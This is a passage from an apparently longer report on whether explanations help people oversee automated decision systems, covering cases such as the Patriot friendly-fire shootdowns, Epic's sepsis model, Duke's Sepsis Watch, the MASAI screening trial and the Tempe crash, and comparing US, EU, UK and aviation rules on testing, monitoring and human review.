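Experiments in control rooms are difficult partly because there are few operators. To have an 80% chance of detecting a difference as large as the one between the cadets and the public (8.3% against 18.2%), researchers would need about 180 independent cases of wrong advice in each group. With 30 operators per group, each would have to receive wrong advice six times. If the tool was wrong once in 20 cases, that would take 120 scenarios per operator, and more in practice because one person's responses are not independent.

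Researchers could make the tool wrong more often, but operators might then become more suspicious than they would be at work. Researchers testing a grid tool could instead hide a few unsafe switching plans among routine ones in simulator training that staff already attend, and collect results over several years. Engineers can calculate whether each plan would overload a line, so there would be agreed answers, which battlefield triage lacks.

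## Deployed systems and accident investigations

Automated systems also give wrong advice in real use, where no experimenter has chosen when the errors occur. Official inquiries and hospital records sometimes show in detail what the system did, what its users knew and how far they relied on it.

### The Patriot shootdowns

Patriot is a US Army air-defence system that tracks objects by radar and fires missiles at those it classifies as hostile. During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, Patriot batteries shot down two allied aircraft, killing three people. Engineers had written the classification rules, so the system did not use machine learning, but its crews depended on its output much as people now depend on AI.

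In the early hours of 23 March, a British Tornado was descending towards its base in Kuwait. A Patriot crew saw a symbol for an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radar, coming directly at them. They sent an electronic "friend or foe" query, received no reply and had about a minute to decide. They fired, as their rules of engagement allowed, and killed both men on board. The Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004) summarises what the British inquiry found:

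- The software's criteria covered anti-radiation missiles from all over the world, not just those Iraq was known to have, and were broad enough to fit a descending Tornado.
- The Tornado's identification equipment had a fault, probably a power failure that triggered no warning in the cockpit.
- The battery had not loaded the codes for a second identification mode, which all coalition aircraft used.
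- The battery's communications equipment was still on its way from the US, so the crew had a poor picture of the surrounding airspace.
- The army had trained the crew "to react quickly, engage early and to trust the Patriot system". If they had waited, the software would probably have reclassified the aircraft as its flight path changed.

On 2 April, another battery shot down a US Navy F/A-18 that the system had classified as a ballistic missile.

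The army already had evidence that the software made such mistakes. In *Looking Back at 20 Years of MANPRINT on Patriot*, a US Army Research Laboratory review, Hawley (2007) reports that a series of operational tests had revealed misclassifications. Developers did not fully fix them, and the information did not reach operator training or procedures. By Jacovi and colleagues' test, the crews' trust was unwarranted because they had not been given this evidence and so could not adjust their trust to it.

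Hawley traces part of this confidence to Patriot's apparent success in the 1991 Gulf War. But during that war, according to a report by congressional auditors quoted in The Register (2004), a software problem stopped a Patriot battery at Dhahran from tracking a Scud missile, which then killed 28 Americans.

The number of friendly aircraft made Patriot look safer than it was. According to the Defense Science Board (2005), which advises the US defence secretary, coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties in the 30 days of the war, while Patriot batteries engaged nine enemy missiles. Two shootdowns in 41,000 sorties is about one in 20,000, but two of the 11 targets that US batteries engaged (18%) were friendly. A crew could watch thousands of aircraft pass without a false alarm and learn little about what to do when the system identified a target.

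An explanation of the classification might not have saved the Tornado. An accurate explanation would have listed the aircraft's flight path and its failure to answer the identification query, both of which suggested a missile. The Patriot crew needed to know that the software sometimes confused aircraft with missiles and that friendly aircraft were approaching the base.

The Defense Science Board recommended giving operators more control. Hawley adds that control requires expertise, since a crew that approves whatever the machine recommends is not supervising it. Training had consisted largely of routine drills, and units often put inexperienced people in key positions. According to a US Army briefing described in Government Executive's *Army describes Patriot missile friendly fire problems* (2003), 12 years of concentrating on ballistic missiles had eroded some of the skills needed to keep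 track of aircraft.

Trust was only one factor. A working identification system on the Tornado would have prevented the first shootdown, whatever the Patriot crew believed about the software. The Defense Science Board also warned that there was often too little data to establish the exact causes. Hawley wrote his review to explain how the army got into this position, not to apportion blame among the crew, the software and the missing equipment.

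### The Epic Sepsis Model

Epic Systems, a major supplier of electronic health records, released a sepsis model in 2018, and hundreds of US hospitals adopted it. The model was a form of logistic regression, which a person can follow if they have the weights, but it was proprietary, so its opacity came more from commercial ownership than from complexity. Epic told hospitals that the model had an AUC of 0.76 to 0.83.

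*External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (2021) tested the model on 38,455 stays at the University of Michigan's hospital and found an AUC of 0.63. At the alert threshold studied, the model missed 1,709 of the 2,552 stays in which patients developed sepsis (67%), although it raised alerts in 6,971 stays. Only 183 of the sepsis patients it flagged had not received timely antibiotics. The alert might therefore have sped up treatment in about one of every 38 flagged stays.

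Much of the gap came from different definitions of sepsis. The University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed* explains that Epic had identified cases from billing codes and dated their onset to when a clinician intervened, for example by ordering antibiotics. Karandeep Singh, one of the researchers, said the model had in effect learned to predict sepsis that clinicians had recognised, at the time they recognised it. His team used a definition closer to that of US health authorities and excluded scores produced after clinicians had acted.

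Jercich's *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power* reports that Epic disputed the study. Singh himself said that Epic's analysis was not wrong and that the two sides defined sepsis and its onset differently. The Michigan definition is more useful to a hospital, because an alert adds little once the doctor has ordered antibiotics.

An explanation could have exposed this fault. The original model used antibiotic orders as an input. An assessor who saw that these orders were raising patients' scores could have asked whether the model was predicting sepsis or reflecting doctors' suspicions.

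Epic released a second version of its sepsis prediction model in 2022. It combines many decision trees, and hospitals can adjust it using their own data. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) tested both versions on 227,091 patient visits at four US health systems. The researchers set the alert threshold at each site so the model caught 60% of sepsis cases.

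| Measure | Version 1, Michigan study of 2021 | Version 1, four health systems | Version 2, four health systems |
|---|---|---|---|
| AUC | 0.63 | 0.65 to 0.84 | 0.82 to 0.92 |
| Sepsis cases caught | 33% | 60% | 60% |
| Flagged patients who had sepsis | 12% | 7% to 14% | 13% to 26% |

The more complex model performed better at every site, with results close to Epic's own figures of 0.83 to 0.86. But the score needed to catch 60% of cases was 14 at one site and 37 at another, so a hospital that copied another's threshold could get far too many alerts or far too few. The model also cannot make reliable predictions in the first hour without a blood count, so the researchers excluded 30% of the patients with sepsis at Michigan.

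A model can also have a high AUC for whole hospital stays yet perform poorly at the moment of an alert. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* (2026) found that version 2 of the sepsis model had an AUC of 0.86 when each stay was counted once, but 0.62 when each prediction was counted, with roughly 24 false alerts for every true one. A nurse deciding whether to act on an alert needs the per-prediction figure, though a hospital manager comparing products might look at the per-stay one.

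These studies provide evidence on how much staff should have relied on the model, but none measured how often staff followed its alerts. They also suggest that many hospitals did not know how much reliance was justified. Wong and colleagues note that health systems commonly introduce such tools without testing them on their own patients. In August 2025, Epic reported that 731 hospitals were using version 2, while more than 100 organisations still used the original.

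### Sepsis Watch

Duke University Hospital in North Carolina built its own sepsis system, Sepsis Watch, and launched it in November 2018 (Sendak, Ratliff and colleagues, 2020, *Real-World Integration of a Sepsis Deep Learning Technology Into Routine Clinical Care*). It uses a neural network that updates each patient's risk every hour and gives no reasons. The developers decided against adding explanations, as they report in *The Human Body is a Black Box* (Sendak, Futoma and colleagues, 2019). Experts often disagree about who has sepsis, and its mechanisms are only partly understood, so it was unclear what a good explanation would contain.

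The developers of Sepsis Watch concentrated on how people would use the system. An earlier alert at Duke had appeared more than 100 times a day for some high-risk patients, and staff cancelled 86% of the notifications. With Sepsis Watch, specialist nurses monitor the scores on a tablet and phone the emergency doctor about each high-risk patient, and the doctor makes the diagnosis.

The team tested the model on Duke's own patients and ran it for three months before launch without using it in care. They worked with clinicians to design a one-page "Model Facts" sheet, based on a medicine label. It lists the model's accuracy, the patients developers tested it on, uses to avoid and reasons to stop using it. One warning on the sheet is that the model does not explain its high scores. Before launch, the clinical team set targets for improvement and discussed turning the system off if it missed them.

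About one in five of Sepsis Watch's high-risk alerts was right. That is similar to version 2 of Epic's model, but the two teams measured accuracy differently, so the figures cannot be used to rank the models. Staff accepted Sepsis Watch even though they knew it would often be wrong, and a nurse checked each alert before it interrupted a doctor.

Sendak and colleagues report that clinicians may have trusted the model too much early in the pilot, but adjusted with experience. Although the designers had not asked them to, nurses began to read the patient's record before telephoning the doctor, which prepared them for the doctor's questions. The model did not explain its score, but the nurse could give medical reasons for taking it seriously. In *Repairing Innovation*, Elish and Watkins describe such work as repairing the disruption that a new system causes to working relationships.

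Sandhu, Lin and colleagues (2020), in *Integrating a Machine Learning System Into Clinical Workflows*, interviewed eight of the nurses and seven emergency doctors. The nurses thought the system was accurate. The doctors trusted it less because they had seen it miss patients who went on to intensive care and flag others who had lung disease. One doctor complained that whenever he or she ordered blood cultures, a call from Sepsis Watch reliably followed within an hour. If so, its alerts sometimes covered cases doctors already suspected, as those from Epic's first version did. Several doctors asked for feedback on cases they had missed and the system had caught.

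This evidence shows that professionals can work with an unexplained model and learn some of its limits, but not that their reliance was appropriate, because nobody reported how often they accepted correct and incorrect alerts. The developers wrote both accounts, and four of the 15 people interviewed had helped to design the system. The evidence that the model works elsewhere is better. *Exploring the Potentials of Artificial Intelligence in Sepsis Management* describes a test on 205,005 visits to four emergency departments in another health system, and *Hyper-inflammation and immunosuppression* (2026) describes the model's performance across sites as strong and such results as uncommon.

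### Can a trial take the place of an explanation?

Some researchers think Duke's priorities were right in general. In *Artificial Intelligence and Black-Box Medical Decisions* (2019), Alex John London points out that doctors prescribed aspirin for decades without knowing how it worked. Medicine also has a long history of plausible explanations for treatments that turned out to be useless or harmful. London concludes that careful evidence of accuracy matters more than an account of the mechanism. In *The false hope of current approaches to explainable artificial intelligence in health care* (2021), Marzyeh Ghassemi, Luke Oakden-Rayner and Andrew Beam add that current explanation methods cannot reliably show whether an individual decision is right, and they recommend thorough validation instead.

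The Swedish breast-screening trial MASAI is among the best examples of such validation. It randomly assigned women to standard screening, in which two radiologists read each mammogram, or to screening with AI. The AI gave each examination a risk score, and one radiologist read the lower-risk examinations while two read the highest-risk ones. AI support raised cancer detection and reduced radiologists' reading workload. The software marked suspicious areas but gave no reasons for its scores.

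Finding more cancers at screening does not prove a benefit, because some would never have caused harm. The trial's main measure was therefore the number of interval cancers, which doctors diagnose between screenings and which include cancers the readers missed. Jessie Gommers and colleagues published the results in *The Lancet* in January 2026.

| Outcome | With AI | Standard double reading |
|---|---|---|
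| Interval cancers per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Share of all cancers found at screening | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Women without cancer correctly cleared | 98.5% | 98.5% |

The rate of interval cancers with AI was 0.88 times the standard rate (95% confidence interval 0.65 to 1.18). This met the trial's criterion for being no worse, but did not establish that AI reduced interval cancers. Together, this result and the lower workload are a good reason for that screening programme to use the system.

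A randomised trial of this kind tests the model together with the radiologists who use it. If radiologists had relaxed too much when the score was low, or wasted time on false alarms, the results would have reflected the harm. This did not require measuring trust or finding out why anyone agreed with the software.

Hildt (2025), in *What Is the Role of Explainability in Medical Artificial Intelligence?*, describes an earlier Danish trial of a model that analysed emergency calls in Copenhagen and alerted dispatchers to possible cardiac arrests. The model recognised more arrests than the dispatchers, and faster, but dispatchers who received its alerts did not identify significantly more arrests than those who didn't. Testing the model's accuracy alone would not have revealed this. The dispatchers seem to have largely disregarded the alerts. Hildt thinks the lack of explanations may have contributed,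 along with poor training and the number of false alerts, but no study has investigated the reasons.

One of the two main objections to the case for validation is that a trial covers only the people, staff and software involved. MASAI's result may not hold in a country with different scanners or less experienced radiologists, or after the supplier retrains the model. The comparison with medicines is weakest here, because aspirin has the same active ingredient in every hospital, while Epic's model needed very different thresholds at different sites and changed completely between versions. Hospitals can test each version locally, but few can afford a trial of 100,000 patients for every update.

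The other reply is that a trial's average results don't identify the individual cases that screening gets wrong. In MASAI, screening with AI still missed about a fifth of cancers, and a radiologist can't use the trial's results to work out which low-risk mammograms contain them. This limit of trials is a reason to use explanations only if they help identify those cases, and most of the experiments with clinicians found little sign that they do. A calibrated confidence score or a second reader may be more useful.

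The asthma rule is a stronger argument against relying on validation alone. A trial that sent pneumonia patients home on a model's advice might have shown that asthmatics were dying, but only after some had died and if the researchers had looked at asthmatics separately. Doctors who read the rule could see the danger before using it on anyone. Inspecting a model can therefore save patients from a harmful trial, but it won't reveal some problems in the model's use that a trial can uncover.

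### Lavender

The public evidence on military targeting is much weaker because armed forces keep both the systems and the results secret. *'Lavender'* (Abraham, 2024), an article published by +972 Magazine and Local Call, reported claims by six anonymous Israeli intelligence officers about a system of that name. They said it had rated people in Gaza by how likely they were to be militants, and at one stage had marked up to 37,000 of them as suspects.

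According to these officers, the army authorised wide use of the system after checking its results for a sample of several hundred people and finding them about 90% accurate. One said he then spent about 20 seconds on each target, mainly to confirm that the person was a man. The Israeli military denied using an AI system to identify militants or predict whether someone was one. It described the software as a database for cross-referencing intelligence, and said analysts had to examine each target independently.

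These remain allegations and a denial, not the findings of an inquiry. If the officers' figures were right, about 3,700 of the 37,000 people would have been wrongly marked. A check that looked only at a target's sex would have caught very few of those errors, so human approval would have added little to the software's accuracy. If the military's account was right, analysts had other evidence they could use to reject a wrong identification. Settling the question would require records of how long analysts spent on each identification, what they looked at and how often they rejected one.

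The former officials' suggestion that people could not keep up with Maven in the 2026 war with Iran is also an opinion, not a measurement of how well people checked Maven's targets.

### The Tempe crash

Transport accidents leave a fuller public record. On 18 March 2018, a self-driving car that Uber was testing struck and killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The US National Transportation Safety Board (2019) published its investigation as *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian*.

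The car's sensors detected the pedestrian 5.6 seconds before the impact. The software classified her in turn as a vehicle, an unknown object and a bicycle, and discarded her earlier movements each time the classification changed. It therefore failed to predict that she would cross the car's path. Its designers had not allowed for pedestrians crossing outside a crosswalk. When the software detected the danger, 1.2 seconds before the impact, it delayed its response by one second, a feature that Uber had added to prevent unnecessary emergency braking.

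The operator was supposed to watch the road and be ready to take over, but had been looking at a mobile phone, which the board named as the probable cause of the crash. The board also found that Uber had assessed the risks inadequately, supervised its operators poorly and lacked adequate measures against automation complacency. Uber had previously reduced the number of people in each car from two to one.

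In this case, the system's internal records helped investigators follow its classifications moment by moment and recommend changes. The records would not have helped an operator who was not looking. Even an attentive operator could hardly have read a changing list of classifications in five seconds, and would have done better to watch the road.

### What records from use leave out

Records from real use include pressures that experiments can only imitate. The Patriot crew had a minute to decide whether they were about to die, and Duke's staff had to handle alerts throughout a shift. Long records can also show changes over time. Duke's developers displayed the model's current output on a large screen in their office because changes in patients or in the data could make the model unreliable.

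The cause of an outcome is much harder to learn from such records. *Impact of a deep learning sepsis prediction model on quality of care* studied two emergency departments in San Diego before and after they introduced the COMPOSER model. The in-hospital death rate from sepsis was 1.9 percentage points lower afterwards, and more patients received the recommended treatment. The model may have saved lives, but this comparison cannot rule out the effect of other changes in care during the same period.

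Using a model can also change the data used to evaluate it. Wong and colleagues counted a patient as having sepsis only if staff had ordered cultures and antibiotics. If an alert prompted those orders, the patient was more likely to count as a correct prediction. The researchers found no rise in recorded sepsis after the new version arrived, so a large distortion is less likely, but a small one is still possible.

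Karraz and Shahin (2026), in *MDEF-AI*, point out that if a doctor is reassured by the absence of an AI alert and misses a diagnosis, the incident report will probably record a human oversight and not mention the AI. They call this reassurance "AI omission trust". It is a hypothesis they have not measured, but it fits the UK breast-screening experiment in which readers missed more cancers when the AI had not flagged them. A hospital that wants to count such cases has to store the model's low scores as well as its alerts.

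Accident investigations have the opposite bias. Because they begin with a failure, they can show how reliance on a system contributed to a disaster, but not how often the same reliance prevented one. No inquiry examined why Patriot crews trusted the software on the nine occasions when it correctly identified a missile, although that trust may have saved lives.

None of these cases included a comparison between staff who received explanations and similar staff who did not. Sepsis Watch might have worked better with explanations, or the nurses might have stopped reading patients' records because the screen already offered a reason. A hospital could find out by showing explanations with a randomly chosen half of its alerts and comparing staff responses and patient outcomes.

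## What regulators and safety assessors accept as evidence

Regulators rarely accept an explanation of a model's behaviour as proof that the model is safe. Most rules for health, defence and infrastructure combine explanations with tests, monitoring and human review. An assurance case makes it easier to see what each can contribute, because every piece of evidence in it must support a particular claim.

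### A fragment of an assurance case

An assurance case starts with a claim about a stated use and divides it into smaller claims until evidence bears directly on each one. McDermid and colleagues consider such cases more important for newer and more complex systems.

Suppose a hospital wants to use software that checks chest X-rays for collapsed lungs. The main claim is that the software can safely rank adult emergency patients' X-rays by urgency, provided a radiologist reads every image. That claim depends on at least four others.

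| Claim | Main evidence | What an explanation can add |
|---|---|---|
| The software misses less than 5% of collapsed lungs | A test on the hospital's own images with confirmed diagnoses | Nothing |
| It works on every scanner and patient group in the stated use | Separate results for each scanner and group, and tests on altered images | Ideas about what to test |
| Radiologists still find the collapsed lungs it misses | A trial in which radiologists read images that the software got wrong | Nothing, unless the trial shows that it helps radiologists |
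| The hospital will notice if the software gets worse | Regular comparison with radiologists' reports, and a limit at which staff switch it off | A warning that the software has begun to use different features |

If the software found the collapsed lung in each of about 60 images, the zero-failure bound would support the first claim with 95% confidence. If it missed one, the hospital would need 93 images in all.

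Explanations are most useful for the second claim. A heat map might show that the software responds to chest drains, the tubes that doctors insert to treat a collapsed lung. If so, the software may be recognising patients who already have a diagnosis. The assessor can check by testing the software on patients without drains, and the result belongs in the assurance case. Heat maps that show nothing suspicious add little, because a map can miss or misrepresent what the software uses.

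The third claim matters because the software and the radiologists work together. Suppose 100 patients a year have a collapsed lung and the software misses five. At the detection rates in the UK breast-screening experiment, radiologists would miss one or two of those five without the software and three with it. Testing the software alone could not show this difference.

McDermid and colleagues suggest that explanations can also help in choosing between models. They compared two neural networks that predict whether an intensive care patient will soon be ready to come off a ventilator. Both were trained on 1,839 hospital admissions and, when tested on 231 others, were almost equally accurate, at 86.5% and 87.1%. They then applied DeepLIFT, an attribution method that usually gives similar results to integrated gradients. The slightly less accurate network gave almost no importance to age, gender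 or ethnicity and more to things a clinician would consider, such as the depth of the patient's breaths. The other network gave more importance to age and gender.

This does not show that the first network is fairer because, as McDermid and colleagues point out, a model that ignores such characteristics can still treat groups unequally. To judge fairness, an assessor would have to compare each network's errors for men and women and for different age groups. Unlike the overall accuracy, the attributions gave the assessor a reason to ask for those figures.

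McDermid and colleagues also expect explanations to become more important in assurance, partly because machine learning is unlikely to be verified as rigorously as conventional software. But weak verification does not make an explanation stronger evidence. McDermid and colleagues are more convincing when they ask developers to explain their own decisions, because assessors can check those explanations. If a developer says that the training images cover every scanner the hospital uses, for example, an assessor can compare that claim with the records.

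### US rules on clinical software

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) considers whether software explains its recommendations when deciding whether to regulate it. The 21st Century Cures Act of 2016 excludes some decision-support software from the definition of a medical device, and *Clinical Decision Support Software* (FDA, 2026) sets out how the agency interprets that exclusion. To qualify for the exclusion, software must offer recommendations to a health professional, use ordinary medical information and not analyse medical images or signals. It must also let the professional independently review the basis of each recommendation, so that they do not rely primarily on the software.

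To make such a review possible, FDA recommends that developers provide:

- the intended use, users and patients
- the information the software needs, and how to obtain it
- a plain-language account of how the algorithm works in general, the data behind it and the results of validation studies
- relevant facts about the individual patient, including any missing or unexpected data.

The recommendations apply even if the software is complex or proprietary. Developers may choose another approach that achieves the same end, and some may need to test whether users can carry out the review. FDA also thinks it helps to show how the software applied its logic to the patient, but most of the list concerns data and validation. This emphasis is sensible because a doctor who learns that the validation studies included no children has a reason to doubt a recommendation for a child, even if a feature attribution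 for that child looks normal.

Software for urgent decisions cannot qualify, because FDA thinks a professional is unlikely to have time to review the basis of the software's recommendations. FDA does not intend to enforce device rules against software that predicts future heart problems from a patient's weight, smoking history, blood pressure and a blood test. If the same software predicted heart problems within the next 24 hours, FDA would regulate it as a device. A sepsis alert that calls for immediate action would presumably be a device too. Covington's *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026) notes that FDA still has not defined when a decision is time-critical.

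Explaining its output could not exempt the collapsed-lung software from regulation as a medical device, because it interprets medical images. FDA officials confirmed in a public briefing in March, *Clinical Decision Support Software, Final Guidance* (2026), that such software remains a device. Its manufacturer would normally have to give the agency evidence of performance, most often by comparing the product with one already on the market. No single minimum accuracy applies to all such software.

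For software that does qualify, doctors' ability to review its reasoning replaces review by FDA. The agency does not check the software's accuracy before doctors use it, so patients depend more on doctors to notice its mistakes.

### The EU AI Act

The EU's AI Act, which EUR-Lex lists as in force, requires developers of systems it classes as high-risk to make them transparent enough for the organisations using them to interpret their output and use it appropriately. The instructions must state the system's accuracy and foreseeable risks and, where applicable, include information that helps explain its output.

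The Act also requires effective human oversight. Overseers must be able to understand the system's limits, disregard its output and stop the system, and must remain aware of automation bias. The organisation using the system must choose overseers with the necessary competence, training and authority. Developers must keep monitoring a system after selling it. The Act requires an "appropriate" level of accuracy but gives no figure, and it does not specify how many errors an overseer should catch.

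Most of these duties do not apply yet. Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, published in July 2026, postponed them because technical standards and national authorities were not ready.

| Provision | Date of application |
|---|---|
| Right to an explanation | 2 August 2026, with the complication described below |
| High-risk duties for listed uses, including critical infrastructure | 2 December 2027 |
| High-risk duties for AI in regulated products, including medical devices | 2 August 2028 |
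| Compliance for high-risk systems intended for public authorities, including older systems | 2 August 2030 |

Other systems already on the market when the duties begin to apply, including further copies of the same model, are exempt until their design changes significantly. A hospital could buy an imaging aid in 2029 that does not have to meet the new requirements, if the manufacturer sold the first copy before August 2028 and has not significantly changed the design since.

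The amendment also narrowed the definition of a safety component, which determines whether AI used in electricity supply is high-risk. Software used only to optimise performance or efficiency no longer counts unless its failure would endanger health and safety. Whether TenneT's switching tool is high-risk would therefore depend on what could happen if it recommended an unsafe plan. If its developers argue that operators would always reject such a plan, they will need evidence to support that claim.

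The right to an explanation lets someone seriously affected by a decision ask what role the AI played and what the main elements of the decision were. Agent Liability EU's *EU AI Act Article 86* points out that this right covers decisions in which a human took part, whereas the EU's data protection rule on automated decisions covers only fully automated ones.

However, the right barely applies in the settings where opaque models are most dangerous. It covers only the high-risk uses listed in the Act, except those in critical infrastructure. The Act treats most medical AI as a regulated product instead of a listed use, so a patient could not normally invoke the right if software missed their collapsed lung, but could if an emergency triage system wrongly gave them low priority. The Act does not cover systems used exclusively for military purposes.

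The amendment postponed the rules that determine which systems are high-risk, but not the right itself, so it is unclear whether anyone can use the right before December 2027.

### Defence

The January 2023 version of US Department of Defense Directive 3000.09 requires autonomous weapons to let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", but it does not require a person to approve every target. Developers must test the weapon in realistic conditions, including against an adversary who adapts, and test it again if machine learning changes how it operates. Trained operators must be able to understand the interface, see the system's status and switch its functions on and off. Senior officials review many autonomous weapons before development and again before use.

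The directive governs weapons, so it largely excludes software such as Maven, which recommends targets to an officer. Yet an officer who approves a target every minute or two may exercise very little judgement. In January 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth issued an AI strategy that told officials to remove obstacles to fielding AI quickly, and it listed test and evaluation among the possible obstacles. The strategy did not change the directive, but it put pressure on test and evaluation, which produces the evidence the directive most depends on.

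The UK Ministry of Defence published JSP 936, its directive on dependable AI, in November 2024. One principle behind it is that the relevant people must appropriately understand AI systems and their outputs, and that designers must give them the means to do so. What counts as appropriate depends on the person's role, so an engineer and a gunner may need different information. Each defence organisation must also have a senior officer responsible for AI, and project teams must assess ethical risks and test systems throughout their life cycle. British defence contractors already had to produce safety cases, so they can include explanations in these alongside other evidence.

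Neither directive sets a maximum error rate. A single limit would make little sense for both a supply-planning tool and a missile, but without one, the people approving each system have to decide how much evidence is enough.

### Infrastructure and aviation

In December 2025 the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), its Australian counterpart and other national agencies published principles for using AI in operational technology, the equipment and software that control physical processes such as the flow of water or electricity. The agencies recommend that operators test AI before connecting it to live equipment, monitor it for deterioration, keep a person responsible for decisions and make sure the process can continue safely if the AI fails. They warn that some models are hard to explain and that staff may lose the skills to work without AI. They also advise against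 letting large language models make safety decisions.

The principles are voluntary and contain no performance threshold. Their most useful feature is their emphasis on safe failure. For example, if a separate protection system disconnects an overloaded line regardless of what the AI recommends, safety depends less on an operator noticing a bad switching plan.

The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) distinguishes between explanations for people operating a system and explanations for engineers, certification staff and accident investigators. A pilot needs brief, relevant information at the right moment, while an investigator may need detailed records afterwards. EASA set out this approach in 2024 guidance and proposed formal specifications for trustworthy AI in November 2025. It also expects "learning assurance", which is evidence that developers controlled data selection, training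 and testing. The 2026 amendment, as published on EUR-Lex, requires the European Commission to take the AI Act's high-risk requirements into account when it writes aviation rules.

Aviation, unlike the other fields, has numerical safety targets, such as no more than one catastrophic failure in a billion flight hours. These targets apply to the aircraft's functions and do not specify how accurate an explanation must be or how reliably a pilot must detect an AI's mistakes.

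| Rules | Explanations | Tests | Monitoring | Human review | Numerical threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FDA, exempt software | Basis of each recommendation | Developer describes validation | No FDA requirement | Essential | None |
| EU AI Act, high-risk systems | Information for interpreting output | Required | Required | Required | None in the Act |
| US Directive 3000.09 | Understandable interface | Required | New tests after changes | "Appropriate" judgement | None |
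| UK JSP 936 | Understanding suited to the role | Required | Throughout the system's life | Suited to the use | None |
| CISA and partners | Encouraged | Recommended | Recommended | Recommended | None |
| EASA, proposed approach | Separate ones for operators and engineers | Required | Required | Depends on the level of automation | Existing targets for aircraft functions |

### Will a person who sees the reasons catch the errors?

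Many of these rules assume that a person who can see the reasons for an output will notice when it is wrong. This happens only if the reasons contain a sign of the error and the reviewer looks closely enough to see it, recognises what it means and is free to act. If any of these conditions is weak, reviewers catch fewer errors. For example, if half of all errors left a sign, and reviewers looked closely 80% of the time and recognised 75% of the signs they saw, they would catch only 30% of the errors (0.5 × 0.8 × 0.75).

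Regulators address some of these stages. FDA recognises that reviewers need time by excluding urgent software, and the AI Act requires reviewers to have training and authority. But FDA cites only one paper, from 2004, for its statement that urgency increases automation bias. Lack of time is also not the only problem, since the radiologists who accepted wrong grades for mammograms were not dealing with an emergency. In Jabbour's experiment, the heat maps contained a sign of the error but restored little of the accuracy lost because of the biased model.

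Knowing about automation bias is not enough to prevent it, since planted errors misled even physicians trained in AI. The EU has relaxed its general duty on staff training. Since July 2026, organisations have had to support their staff's knowledge of AI, but the law states that they need not guarantee any particular level.

Human review is still useful, since experienced radiologists and cardiologists caught many of the errors in the experiments. It can serve as a safeguard in an assurance case, but only to the extent that tests have shown it catches errors with the people, information and time available in actual use.

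Such a measurement can be small. To show with 95% confidence that reviewers catch at least 90% of errors, an assessor would need a test with about 29 independent errors, all of which the reviewers catch. A hospital could mix archived cases that its software got wrong into a training session. Airport security already does this with software that adds images of weapons to X-rays of real bags and records whether screeners notice them. Reviewers may be more alert when they know they are being tested, so the errors should be rare and unannounced where possible.

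None of the rules compared here sets a minimum for how many errors reviewers must catch. With such a minimum, an assessor could test a claim of "effective oversight" and judge whether a particular explanation helped reviewers catch enough additional errors to justify the time it takes to read.

### Other reasons to require explanations

A regulator may have good reasons to demand explanations even if these do not help a nurse catch errors. Hildt argues that people who do not know how a model reached its output can only choose whether to rely on it, which makes it harder to hold them accountable for an informed decision. A doctor may also need to tell a patient what part the software played before the patient can consent to treatment. Hildt acknowledges that there is little empirical evidence on whether explanations have these benefits.

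Accountability also requires developers to justify their choices, which an attribution cannot do. McDermid and colleagues noted in 2021 that it was unclear whether a doctor who did not examine a model's prediction closely enough would breach the legal duty of care. If courts hold doctors responsible for every error because they were shown the model's reasons, explanations could shift blame to the people least able to prevent the harm. Regulators can reduce that risk by requiring developers to show that doctors' review of predictions works.

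A person who wants to contest a decision needs to know what to challenge. If an emergency triage system used the wrong age or an old test result, a short account of the main factors may let the patient point out the mistake. The patient has more time than the nurse did and knows facts missing from the record. But an explanation gives little protection unless someone has the power to reconsider the decision, and it may come too late to prevent harm.

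The strongest case for explanations is that they help find faults, because not every explanation has to be useful for this purpose. A single readable rule exposed the danger in the pneumonia models, and stored classifications helped investigators explain the Tempe crash. Regulators can support fault-finding by requiring developers to keep detailed records and give assessors enough access to run their own tests. The AI Act's rules for high-risk systems require automatic logging, and organisations using these systems will generally have to keep the logs for at least six months.
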